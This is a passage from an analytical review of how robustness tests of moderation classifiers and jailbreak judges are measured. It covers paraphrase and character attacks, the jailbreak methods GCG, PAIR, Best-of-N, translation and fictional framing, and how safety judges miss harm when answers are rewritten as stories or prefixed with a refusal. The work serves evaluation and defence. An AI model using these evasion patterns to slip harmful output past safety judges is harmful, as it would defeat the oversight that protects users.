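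*TaeBench* (2025), by Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, shows a similar problem with abusive comments. One edit turned "incompetent idiots" running a city into "capable geeks", although it came from a family of attacks that required a sentence similarity above 0.84. The changed film date was among Przybyła and colleagues' highest-scoring edits, even though they used BLEURT, which should handle such changes better because its training included contradictory sentences. They mention negation as a reason for choosing it.

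Thresholds also differ from attack to attack. Among the attacks Zhu and colleagues ran, one word-replacement attack required a cosine similarity above 0.9 between the sentences, and an attack that mixes character and word edits required 0.8. DeepWordBug had no semantic limit and could make up to 29 single-character changes, enough to rewrite most of a short comment. Another word-replacement attack had no special limit. The limits also use different scales, because some refer to the angle itself and others to its cosine. Any difference in these attacks' success rates therefore partly reflects how strictly each one had to preserve the meaning.

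Morris and colleagues showed that limits on replacement words can change which attack looks more successful. TextFooler replaces words one at a time, starting with those that influence the classifier most. GeneticAttack keeps a population of altered texts and combines the most promising ones. TextFooler had the higher published success rate, but it also had looser limits. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same loose limits on 1,000 film reviews, GeneticAttack's succeeded on 95.0 per cent and TextFooler's on 91.1 per cent. Under strict limits, the figures were 12.0 and 10.6 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. TextFooler's published lead therefore came from its looser limits, and GeneticAttack's better result required over 40 times as many queries to the classifier.

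### Are the altered texts still harmful?

People can judge whether an edit preserves meaning, which similarity scores only estimate. For each attack and dataset, Morris and colleagues took 100 altered reviews that had fooled a classifier and asked ten people per review whether the changes preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4.

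They then used human ratings to set stricter thresholds for TextFooler: 0.9 for pairs of words and 0.98 for whole sentences, along with a grammar check. Average ratings rose to about 4. The attack's success rate fell from 85–95 per cent, depending on the dataset, to 5–15 per cent. Most of that drop came from the word threshold. When the researchers removed it and kept the other limits, the success rate returned to 53–87 per cent.

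The strict limits excluded edits that changed the meaning, but they also excluded faithful edits that scored below the thresholds, so we can't conclude that the classifiers of 2020 were robust. The experiment shows that we can learn little from a success rate unless the standard for preserving meaning is stated and tested.

The wording of the question put to human raters also matters. Morris and colleagues warn against asking how "similar" two texts are, because people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning differs. A human study that asked this question would favor small edits, much as a character score does.

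A moderation classifier's output should depend on whether a text breaks the policy, and a text can lose much of its meaning and still break it. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, studied labels directly by asking 378 participants whether short reviews were positive or negative. Some reviews were original, and others had been altered by one of nine word-level attacks. Participants gave the expected label to 88.8 per cent of the originals and 71.9 per cent of the altered texts.

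The paper's main result is that people would put 28.1 per cent of altered texts in a different class. But they disagreed with the expected label on 11.2 per cent of the originals, so some of the disagreement on altered texts is ordinary labelling error. A rough correction assumes participants read reversed reviews as accurately as original ones. If f is the share of altered reviews that were reversed, then 0.719 = 0.888 × (1 − f) + 0.112 × f, which gives f of about 0.22. The assumption is generous, because some altered reviews were probably just hard to understand.

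The differences between attacks matter more for neutrality. Participants gave the expected label to 87.5 per cent of the texts from the most faithful attack, but to only 55.4 per cent from each of the two least faithful, which is close to guessing. All nine attacks replace words and would count as one type in most comparisons. Pooling them would average edits that rarely changed the label with edits that often did.

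Dyrmishi and colleagues also found no correlation between the number of altered words and whether people gave the expected label, which is further evidence against using the size of an edit to judge its faithfulness. Participants gave the expected label to 85.9 per cent of TextFooler's texts, but rated them only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning. An edit can make a film review clumsy and inaccurate and still leave it clearly negative. It is uncertain whether the same holds for threats or abuse, since all the texts were reviews of at most 50 words.

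Zhu and colleagues ran 25 attack variants on abusive comments and collected 936,742 altered comments that had fooled at least one of three toxicity classifiers. Automatic filtering removed about 70 per cent of the comments, leaving the 264,672 that make up the TaeBench dataset. Nearly half of the comments removed were exact duplicates of others, so the share removed does not show how many had lost their toxicity. Human annotators judged 88.5 per cent of a sample of 200 unfiltered comments toxic, so about 11.5 per cent were no longer toxic, with a margin of four or five percentage points either way.

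Achara and Chhabra checked their rewritten comments by hand and found that 19 of 200 harmful comments from one source and 16 of 100 from Reddit had become harmless. Their examples suggest this happened because GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to replace rude words with polite ones. In the study of sensitive sentences mentioned earlier, experts noticed the same softening in GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases. Chat models may be prone to this when they rewrite text, so a tester who uses one to produce "meaning-preserving" edits can end up measuring the effect of softer language.

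### How lost harm inflates the miss rate

Let m be the share of truly harmful texts that a classifier misses, and q the share of harmless texts that it correctly passes. If a share λ of the altered texts is no longer harmful but keeps the old label, then

apparent miss rate = (1 − λ) × m + λ × q.

A classifier might miss 10 per cent of harmful texts and pass 95 per cent of harmless ones. If 20 per cent of the altered texts are no longer harmful but are still labelled harmful in the test, its apparent miss rate is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.27, or 27 per cent. Correct verdicts counted as errors account for 19 of those 27 percentage points.

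Now suppose that misspelling makes only 2 per cent of texts harmless. The same classifier's apparent miss rate on misspelled texts is 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.95, or about 12 per cent. The classifier would appear more than twice as weak against rewriting as against misspelling, even though it misses 10 per cent of the harmful texts in both cases.

An inherited label of this kind has the same flaw as the neutral but useless judge that calls every text harmful. It does not separate texts that evade the classifier from texts that are no longer harmful, so each attack type gets credit for the texts it has made harmless.

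If a tester knows λ and q, solving for m removes the distortion:

m = (apparent miss rate − λ × q) / (1 − λ).

The correction shows that lost harm cannot explain the result for the rewritten Reddit comments. After the rewriting, OpenAI's service no longer flagged 65 per cent of the comments it had originally flagged. If 16 per cent of all those originally flagged had become harmless, as in the hand-checked sample, and the service passed every one of them, it would still have missed (0.65 − 0.16) / 0.84, or 58 per cent, of those that remained harmful. However, the hand check assessed only whether a comment was still harmful, and each service has its own definition of harm. Some of the printed examples were merely rude to begin with, so a service might reasonably pass the polite versions.

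Edits that make a harmful text harmless distort the measured miss rate most for good classifiers. Zhu and colleagues tested four moderation systems on TaeBench. An early version of Llama Guard missed 77 per cent of the altered Wikipedia comments, and NeMo Guardrails, running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, missed 9 per cent. Even after filtering, about 6 per cent of the comments in TaeBench were not toxic. These comments hardly affect the figure for Llama Guard, but they could account for as many as six of the nine points for NeMo Guardrails. If a classifier truly misses 1 per cent of harmful texts and passes 95 per cent of harmless ones, mislabelling 5 per cent of the altered texts as harmful would raise its apparent miss rate to 5.7 per cent, and most of its recorded misses would be correct verdicts.

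Llama Guard's high figure needs caution for a different reason. The TaeBench annotation guide counts requests for non-explicit advice about sex as toxic, but another policy may allow them. A classifier that applies its own policy correctly can therefore miss a text that the benchmark labels toxic, whether or not the text has been edited.

### Automatic filters and their cost

Checking 900,000 altered comments by hand is impractical, so testers who want large datasets have to filter them automatically. A filter also applies the same rule to every attack, which is better than using separate limits for each one. In TaeBench, filtering raised the share of toxic comments from 88.5 to 94.2 per cent, which cut the share of wrong labels by about half.

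The last filtering step appears to have discarded about three valid (toxic) comments for each invalid one. It kept a comment only if two models both classified it as toxic: Mistral 7B, a small chat model that was right 76 per cent of the time, and a classifier that the researchers had trained on human labels. This reduced the dataset from about 402,000 comments to 265,000. Judging by the samples of 200 that people labelled before and after, the step removed roughly 33,000 comments that were not toxic and 104,000 that were. These estimates are loose because the samples are small.

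A toxicity filter can bias a robustness test because it is itself a moderation classifier and may fail on the same edits as the classifier being tested. Discarding valid texts at random, by contrast, would only shrink the dataset. Suppose 1,000 altered texts are all truly harmful and the tested classifier misses 300 of them. If the filter wrongly discards 60 per cent of the missed texts but only 15 per cent of the caught ones, 120 missed and 595 caught texts remain, so the measured miss rate is 17 per cent instead of 30. If the two classifiers share a weakness on paraphrases but not on misspellings, the filter lowers the measured miss rate only for paraphrases.

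Quality filters can favour one kind of edit more directly. Zhu and colleagues also removed comments that did not look natural, using a model trained on human judgments. One question that guided the annotators was whether the author seemed to have replaced characters on purpose to disguise the meaning. People do this to evade moderation, so a filter built on this question tends to remove realistic character-level attacks and keep word-level ones. The naturalness step removed only about 23,000 comments, which limits the effect in this case.

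A strict similarity threshold has the opposite effect on the mix of edits. Swapping one word in a long sentence can easily leave the similarity above 0.98, while a paraphrase that changes every phrase probably can't, however faithful it is. Morris and colleagues chose 0.98 because people accepted word replacements at that level, as measured by one particular encoder. People might accept paraphrases at a much lower similarity, and a deleted "not" might pass at any threshold. A test that compares kinds of edit therefore needs a separately calibrated threshold for each kind, or a filter that checks whether the text still breaks the policy. In both cases, people have to label samples of both the discarded and the kept texts to find out which kind of edit the filter has left underrepresented.

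## Do automated judges err equally on the outputs of different attacks?

Studies from 2026 reach very different conclusions about how well judges score chat models' answers to attacks. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges did little better than guessing. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, found a judge that agreed with people more than 90% of the time. The studies differ in which answers people labelled and in what counted as harmful, and both differences affect some attacks more than others.

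### Near-chance accuracy

*A Coin Flip for Safety* used 100 harmful requests, drawn at random from the 400 in the HarmBench test set. The researchers put them to four open-weight chat models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, and Qwen3 32B. One sentence of the paper counts four attacks, but the study covers five:

- *Direct prompting* leaves the request unchanged and collects several answers.
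- *GCG* adds a string of characters that an automated search has optimized.
- *GCG-REINFORCE* runs a similar search but steers it with a judge's verdicts.
- *Best-of-N* makes random character changes in many copies of the request and keeps the answer that a judge rates as most harmful.
- *PAIR* has a second language model reword the request repeatedly.

People rated the answers from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful. They rated the model's willingness to help, not the quality of the help, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers, and Labelbox annotators labelled 4,272. In a check of 90 assignments, the researchers agreed with 95 per cent of the harmful-or-harmless labels.

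The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges on 2,746 answers: Aegis-Guard, Llama Guard 3, JailJudge and HarmBench's own classifier. Half of the answers for each pairing of attack and model were harmful, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. On direct prompts, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 58 per cent of the larger Gemma's. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers, JailJudge's AUROC (called AUC earlier) ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG. Guessing gives 0.5, so a different cutoff would not have helped much.

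If a judge's accuracy on a balanced set really differs between two attacks, at least one of its error rates must differ too. But the 2,746 answers cover 20 pairings, or about 137 each, so each accuracy figure has a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way. The 45 per cent is therefore compatible with guessing, and the 13-point gap between the two models is only just larger than chance would readily produce.

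The gap is still a reason not to quote a single error rate for each attack. Direct prompting was among the hardest attacks to judge on Llama 3.1 8B but considerably easier on the larger Gemma. The mix of requests also matters, because attacks do not all succeed on the same ones. Average accuracy rose to 70 per cent when the researchers kept only the 41 requests on which judges did best.

### The effect of labelling only flagged answers

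People labelled only answers that a fifth judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had already scored as harmful. Most attempts fail, and Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so labelling everything would have spent the budget on obvious refusals. But this filter means that every harmless answer in the labelled set is one the fifth judge wrongly scored as harmful, and other judges are likely to make the same mistake on many of them.

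In this invented example, an attack produces 1,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful and 900 are harmless. StrongREJECT flags 90 answers in each group. A second judge then scores all 1,000.

| | All answers | Answers that StrongREJECT flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 100 | 90 |
| Of these, the second judge flags | 85 | 80 |
| Harmless answers | 900 | 90 |
| Of these, the second judge flags | 80 | 70 |
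| True positive rate | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| False positive rate | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy | 90.5% | 55.6% |

The second judge is fairly good overall but close to guessing on the answers that StrongREJECT flagged. The near-chance results in *A Coin Flip for Safety* also concern flagged answers. They show that the four judges were poor at telling StrongREJECT's correct flags from its false ones, which matters to anyone who planned to use them as a second opinion. They do not show that the judges were near chance on everything the attacks produced, although the paper's conclusion is worded that broadly.

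The annotators saw only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, which also complicates the comparison of attacks. Suppose StrongREJECT's false alarms are mostly nonsense for GCG and mostly evasive half-answers for PAIR. A judge that errs equally often on each attack's answers overall could then have different error rates on the labelled ones. We also can't tell from these labels whether some attacks produce more harmful answers that StrongREJECT misses.

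Labelling mistakes explain much less of the result. If 5 per cent of all labels were wrong, with mistakes equally likely in both directions, a perfect judge would still match about 90 per cent of the labels in the balanced set.

### Best-of-N falls from first to last

Selective labelling works well for measuring StrongREJECT's precision. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest measured success rate of the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision on that attack. They conclude that Best-of-N led because of false positives, which accumulate when an attack produces many answers for a judge to score.

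A large share of Best-of-N's flagged answers were harmless, which is good evidence that its measured success rate was inflated. Its rank after correction is less certain, because the success rate is measured per goal and precision per answer. If 22 per cent of flagged answers are truly harmful and a goal has five of them, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.78<sup>5</sup>, or 71 per cent, provided the five are independent. Multiplying the measured success rate by 0.22 would therefore understate the success of an attack that produces several flagged answers per goal. The researchers separately chart how this chance grows with the number of flagged answers, and advise testers to collect several per request.

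Overall precision is also unclear, because the paper's figures conflict. It gives 1,437 harmful answers as 78 per cent of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22 per cent, but the counts imply the reverse. Nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's alarms were false if the counts are right, but only about one in five if the percentages are. The counts are more plausible because, according to the paper, the number of answers fell with each step up the harm scale.

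The paper's other mistakes are less serious. It gives the total number of labels as 6,442 in one place and 6,642 elsewhere. The larger number matches the sum of the two batches and the conference abstract. Average accuracy before the selection of 41 requests is 57 per cent in the text and 53 per cent in a caption. The paper also lists PAIR among the attacks that work without a judge's feedback, after describing it as using that feedback. This classification matters because the researchers' explanation links false positives to how closely each attack interacts with a judge.

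### Three scoring methods and eight attacks

Nguyen and colleagues did not have reference labels for their main comparison. They scored eight attacks in three ways, using 50 requests to each of three target models, or 150 cases per attack. The simplest method counts an answer as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. The second is a classifier from 2023, trained on answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. The third gives the language model Qwen3-30B the written instructions of StrongREJECT.

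These are the success rates over all 150 cases, in per cent:

| What the attack does to the request | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translates it into a language with little training data | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| Has a second model reword it (PAIR) | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Has the target model reword it | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| Places it in a fictional scenario (DeepInception) | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
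| Adds an optimized string (GCG) | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| Adds text from a genetic search (AutoDAN) | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| Phrases it persuasively | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Puts examples of harmful answers before it | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |

Translation ranks first under two methods and last under the third. The fictional scenario ranks last under the trained classifier and second under Qwen3. A single adjustment for strictness could not reconcile these two judges, because the classifier is far more lenient than Qwen3 on translation and far stricter on the fictional scenario.

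Part of the disagreement may arise because the methods judged different answers. The translation attack produced four candidate answers per request. The phrase check counted a success if at least one contained no refusal, the trained classifier judged one picked by a separate scorer, and Qwen3 scored the candidates and kept the highest score. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their records do not fully specify which candidates each method received. The fictional scenario avoids this problem because it produced only one answer per request.

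Qwen3-30B also helped to build two of the attacks it later scored, by writing the persuasive requests and guiding PAIR's search. A judge might give higher scores to answers to prompts it had written. The persuasive requests ranked first under Qwen3, but PAIR ranked only sixth, so there is no consistent sign of such an advantage.

### Why disagreement does not identify the mistaken judge

For the fictional scenario, the trained classifier flagged no successes and Qwen3 flagged 56 out of 150. If Qwen3 was always right, the true success rate was 37.3 per cent and the classifier missed every harmful answer. The data also fit a true rate of zero, with all 56 of Qwen3's flags being false positives, and many possibilities in between. Each judge gives only one measured rate, which depends on three unknowns, namely the true success rate and the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates.

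If both judges applied the same definition of harm, at least one was wrong on each of the 56 answers on which they disagreed, so one of them made at least 28 mistakes. The disagreement doesn't imply any mistakes if they applied different definitions, since both could then be right by their own standard.

For translation, reading a few answers is more informative than all the automatic scores. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna answers that the separate scorer had picked for the trained classifier. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English. At most 19 could therefore have been harmful, but the classifier had counted 40 successes. At least 21 of those were false positives, so its false positive rate on these answers was 68 per cent or more.

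The classifier flagged none of the 50 answers that the same model gave to the fictional scenario. Its false positive rate there was zero, unless all 50 answers were harmful, which is hard to believe because 11 contained a refusal phrase. So on this model, the classifier's false positive rate differed greatly between translation and fiction, at least if an echoed request counts as harmless. The researchers read the answers without a formal labelling procedure, but recognizing an echoed request takes little judgment.

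Such extreme differences may be less common with current systems. Of the three target models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2-7B date from 2023, and Qwen3-8B is a small model from 2025. A stronger model would be less likely to treat a translated request as a translation exercise, so it would produce fewer of the echoes that misled the classifier. It could also give more capable answers in the foreign language, which might cause different errors. The target models in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are from 2024 and 2025 and have at most 32 billion parameters, so neither study measures judges' error rates on outputs from the leading models of late 2026.

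### Six judges against human labels

Mu compared six judges on two existing sets of human-labelled answers. One judge was HarmBench's classifier, used as released. The other five were prompting methods. To keep differences between models from affecting the comparison of these five, Mu ran them all on the same recent language model, a version of Qwen3.8-27B altered to refuse less.

The first dataset, JailbreakQR, contains 400 answers that four models from 2023 or earlier gave under five attacks. Three people labelled each answer as a failure, a partial success or a success. Mu counted partial successes as successes. The second dataset, JailMeter-Eva, contains 330 answers that GPT-4o mini gave under eight attacks. It excludes refusals, and only 73 of its answers are successes.

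The best judge was JADES, which breaks a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the answer deals with each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3 per cent of JailbreakQR and 95.2 per cent of JailMeter-Eva, with false positive rates of 5.8 and 3.9 per cent. StrongREJECT's written instructions came second, agreeing on 89.5 and 93.0 per cent, and HarmBench's classifier came third on both sets, with 88.3 per cent on JailbreakQR.

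High agreement on JailMeter-Eva is partly due to its many failures, since a judge that called every answer a failure would be right 77.9 per cent of the time. A judge given JailbreakBench's prompt for a single overall verdict was right 85.5 per cent of the time, but only 64.7 per cent of the answers it flagged were successes. JADES did much better on both measures. Its published rates imply that it caught 67 of the 73 successes and wrongly flagged 10 of the 257 failures.

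The people who developed JADES also created JailbreakQR, so the dataset and the judge may reflect the same assumptions about what counts as success. Mu raises this concern and gives more weight to results that hold on both datasets. JADES also ranked first on JailMeter-Eva, which was released with a rival judge, and this suggests that its lead on JailbreakQR was not due only to shared assumptions.

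Mu aimed to examine whether judges behave consistently across attacks, but the results include no error rates by attack, and the only appendix reviews related work. The judges rank similarly on the two datasets, but this doesn't show that they are consistent across attacks, because a judge can outperform the others on both datasets and still be biased in favour of one attack over another.

Agreement of 95 per cent also does not rule out a serious bias. JADES made about 16 mistakes on JailMeter-Eva. If the eight attacks contributed equally, each supplied about 41 answers. If all 16 mistakes were on one attack, JADES's accuracy on that attack would be about 61 per cent. Such a concentration is unlikely, but a milder one could still distort a close comparison between attacks.

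A judge validated on many attacks can still be used to score attacks that were not in the validation set. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* calibrated its judge on 859 human-labelled answers covering ten attacks. Nine people labelled an initial 40 answers, and a single reviewer labelled each of the rest. The benchmark later added two attacks with no labelled answers and left one attack out of the results because of a limitation in the judge, so at least one of the eleven attacks it reports had no human labels.

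### How the samples differ

*A Coin Flip for Safety* and Mu's comparison both include HarmBench's classifier, so it is the best guide to why their results differ. Its judgments matched people's on 88.3 per cent of JailbreakQR but on only 45 and 58 per cent of the two groups of directly prompted answers. Because the classifier was the same, the difference must come from the answers and the labels.

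JailbreakQR includes refusals, which most judges recognize easily, but this can't fully explain the leading judges' good results, since they also did well on JailMeter-Eva, which has no refusals. The more important difference is probably that neither of Mu's datasets consists only of answers that had already triggered another judge. Safety judges don't necessarily mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one just because it rambles instead of refusing. The target models and attacks also differ, and nobody has yet separated these effects by running JADES on the labelled answers from *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

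*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) covers newer target models and includes human labels for 600 answers. Of these, 400 came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, balanced between answers that an automated setup of three evaluators had scored as successes and answers it had scored as failures. The setup agreed with the human labels on 89.0 per cent of all 600 answers. It wrongly flagged only 2.3 per cent of harmless answers but missed 23.6 per cent of the true successes, a weakness that would have stayed almost entirely hidden if people had labelled only the flagged answers.

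The judge missed 33 per cent of true successes in biology but only 11.4 per cent in cyber. This difference could distort a comparison of attacks even if their style had no effect on the judge. If one attack produced 100 true successes in biology and another produced 100 in cyber, the judge would catch about 67 in biology and 89 in cyber. Miss rates differed much less between the two target models, at 24.7 per cent for Gemini and 23.0 per cent for Grok.

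### How the definitions differ

The name StrongREJECT refers to three different judges in these studies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used the fine-tuned scorer to select answers, Nguyen and colleagues gave the written instructions to Qwen3-30B, and Mu gave them to Qwen3.8-27B. An accuracy figure for one judge does not apply to the others.

Definitions of success also treat partial help differently. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues used, the judge rates an answer from 1 to 5 for how specific it is (s) and how convincing it is (c). For an answer that is not a refusal, the score is

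(s + c − 2) / 8,

and it has to exceed 0.5 to count as a success. An answer with a middling 3 on both scales scores exactly 0.5 and fails. The annotators in *A Coin Flip for Safety* would count an answer as harmful if it gave some relevant information with heavy caveats, and Mu counted partial successes too. An attack that mostly draws out half-answers would do much better under their definitions.

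Fiction shows most clearly how a judge's definition of harm can favour an attack. On the scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a model that largely complies but presents its answer as fictional gets a 4, which counts as harmful. The standard in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* permits, for most kinds of harm, a story that neither endorses the harmful act nor gives usable help with it. Two judges could apply these definitions correctly and report very different success rates for a fictional-scenario attack, while agreeing closely on attacks that produce plain instructions. A judge's error rates for each attack are therefore meaningful only when measured against reference labels that follow the same definition as the judge.

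## Does a verdict change when only the presentation changes?

If a judge misses more harm in one attack's answers than in another's, its error rates alone can't show whether it is reacting to the style of the answers or to their content. The same problem arises when testers compare chat models. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same clinical answers from several models. GPT-5.4-nano called far more of them unsafe than Sonnet did. The gap was 54 percentage points on answers by Gemini 3.5 Flash but only about 5 on answers by Grok 4.3. The larger gap on Gemini's answers could be due to their tone or to the number of borderline claims in them.

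An experiment can separate the two explanations. The tester takes an answer with a reference label, rewrites it in another style, checks that the label still holds, and gives both versions to the judge. Topic, target model and difficulty are the same within each pair, so they can't explain a changed verdict. The comparison is reliable only if the rewriting preserves meaning, as edits in a test of semantic robustness must.

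### Four judges and three styles

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on HarmBench's classifier, WildGuard, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, all open models built or trained to detect harm. They drew 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from 300 human-labelled answers in JailbreakBench, a benchmark of attacks on chat models. Mistral Nemo, a chat model with 12 billion parameters, rewrote each answer as bullet points, as formal news and as a story, with instructions to keep the meaning, key words and information.

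The researchers then had people label the rewritten answers without showing them the original labels. The new labels' agreement with the originals was 1.00 for bullet points, 0.99 for news and 1.00 for stories. So the changes below can't be due to harmful answers becoming harmless when rewritten, which inflated miss rates in the tests of paraphrases. Each cell gives the number of harmful answers missed, out of 50, then the number of harmless answers flagged, out of 50.

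| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 6 / 11 | 7 / 8 | 12 / 10 | 18 / 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 / 5 | 24 / 5 | 26 / 4 | 35 / 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 / 6 | 1 / 6 | 2 / 8 | 1 / 9 |
| WildGuard | 1 / 6 | 1 / 5 | 1 / 5 | 6 / 3 |

Rewriting the answers as stories raised the false negative rate of HarmBench's classifier, the share of harmful answers it missed, from 0.12 to 0.36. Llama Guard 3's rate barely changed. Bullet points reduced every judge's errors, but only by one or two per 100 answers.

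With 50 harmful answers, the rise in misses for HarmBench's classifier is unlikely to be chance. The totals don't show how many individual verdicts changed, but at most 18 answers went from caught to missed and 6 from missed to caught. Even with those numbers, an exact McNemar test, which checks whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance allows, gives a p-value of about 0.02. WildGuard's rise from 1 miss to 6 is weaker evidence. The strongest case for a real rise is that five answers went from caught to missed and none went the other way, and that gives a p-value of 0.06.

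Three of the judges flagged fewer harmful and harmless answers when the answers were presented as stories. This would happen if the story style lowered every answer's score, an effect that AUC does not measure. Llama Guard 3 flagged slightly more stories than original answers. HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3 flagged nearly the same number of original answers (55 and 54 of 100), but they flagged 39 and 58 of the stories. In both versions, 50 of the 100 answers were harmful.

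### What a rewrite can change besides style

Eiras and colleagues print one harmful answer alongside its story version. The original lists methods in general terms and breaks off mid-sentence. The story adds imagery and invented dialogue and has a proper ending. A person can reasonably call both harmful, but they may not be equally specific or useful to someone with bad intentions.

A yes-or-no label doesn't record such a difference. If some stories went from clearly harmful to only just harmful, a judge with a slightly higher threshold for harm would miss more of them even if it ignored style. Part of the 24-point rise could therefore reflect a change in content. Separate ratings of specificity and usefulness would show how much.

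The nearly perfect human agreement suggests that most of the 100 answers were clear cases. Style may matter more on borderline answers, where a small change in score can change the verdict. The styles are also artificial, and Mistral Nemo's ornate prose may differ from the stories that chat models write when given a fictional framing.

Testers who skip the human labels have more trouble telling whether a changed verdict is a mistake. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six open guard models, which are moderation classifiers for chat systems, and counted how often at least one paraphrase of an answer changed the label. This happened to fewer than 1 per cent of the answers that a model had confidently scored as safe, but to between 36 and 75 per cent of those it had confidently scored as unsafe. However, the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the paraphrases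 and decided which ones preserved the meaning. If it softened the harmful answers, as larger models did in the studies described earlier, some of the changed verdicts were correct.

A low rate of changed verdicts can also be misleading. Pinneri and Louizos trained the guard models to give every paraphrase of an answer the average score of the set. The verdicts became much more stable, but largely because the models drifted towards calling everything safe, and their accuracy on a human-labelled benchmark fell. A more cautious training target also made verdicts more stable and raised accuracy for five of the six models. On styles absent from training, such as legal jargon and Shakespearean English, the larger Llama Guard 3 changed fewer of its confident "unsafe" verdicts (37 per cent instead of 58) but more of its confident "safe" ones (10 per cent instead of 6).

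### Adding a sentence to an unchanged answer

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) add a fixed piece of text before or after each answer without rewriting the answer itself. They tested nine additions on eight judges, one of which only searched for refusal phrases, using 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals from JailbreakBench.

They report the share of initially correct verdicts that became wrong. Random variation alone can produce such changes, so they also had most of the judges score the same text three times and counted how often the three verdicts differed. The table gives both measures as percentages for three of the additions to harmful answers.

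| Judge | Differs on repeats | Opening refusal | Claim of use in a course | Ethical reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.5 | 19.9 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, stricter instructions | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3 | 8.3 | 12.3 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

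Most judges' verdicts hardly changed, except for two. An opening refusal reversed a fifth of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, while Llama Guard 4 was more sensitive to a claim that the material was for a course. Taking the majority verdict from three runs only reduced GPT-4o-mini's reversal rate to 18.2 per cent. DeepSeek-Chat's verdicts changed no more often than its ordinary inconsistency would explain.

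The two most effective additions, a refusal and a stated purpose, change more than style because each adds a claim, although the harmful text remains. Additions that changed only the tone reversed on average 2.1 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, 1.7 per cent of Llama Guard 4's, and at most 0.6 per cent for the other language-model judges. For harmful answers, none of these effects passed the study's test for a consistent direction after correction for multiple comparisons.

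These effects are far smaller than the 24-point rise that Eiras and colleagues found with stories, but the studies don't contradict each other. A story changes the whole text, whereas an added sentence leaves the harmful text unchanged. Zhou and colleagues also did not test HarmBench's classifier, ShieldGemma or WildGuard, the three judges that missed more harm in stories.

Two annotators, one of them an author of the paper, checked 100 changed verdicts and confirmed 90 as errors by the judge. In the other ten, the answer contained usable harmful content, but the benchmark had labelled it a refusal. The answers came from old target models such as Vicuna-13B, and a length limit cut off about 60 per cent of them mid-sentence.

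### Instructions and newer judges

The first two rows of the table show GPT-4o-mini under two different sets of instructions. Both sets told the model to judge content and not tone, and the first even included a warning that an answer is still unsafe if it refuses and then gives harmful detail. The second set was shorter and had the model check only for specific, convincing and actionable harmful content. The effect of the opening refusal fell from 19.9 per cent with the first set to 1.7 per cent with the second. Style sensitivity therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model, so testers who reword the instructions need to measure it again.

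Rewording a judge's instructions can change its verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that equivalent descriptions of the judge's role made the same Claude Sonnet judge more or less strict. The study had no reference labels, so it can't show which wording gave better verdicts.

The judges in Zhou and colleagues' study date from 2024 and 2025, and the chat models among them are their makers' small or mid-sized versions. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) includes a newer and larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, and tests it on 200 items by rewording the policy it applies. Repeating the same test changed 6.3 per cent of its verdicts, and equivalent rewordings changed no more than that. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 59 per cent, all in the expected direction. GPT-5.6 Sol distinguished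 changes of meaning from changes of wording much better than the smaller judges did. But the test varied the policy and not the answers, so the model might still react to a story.

### Apologies and length

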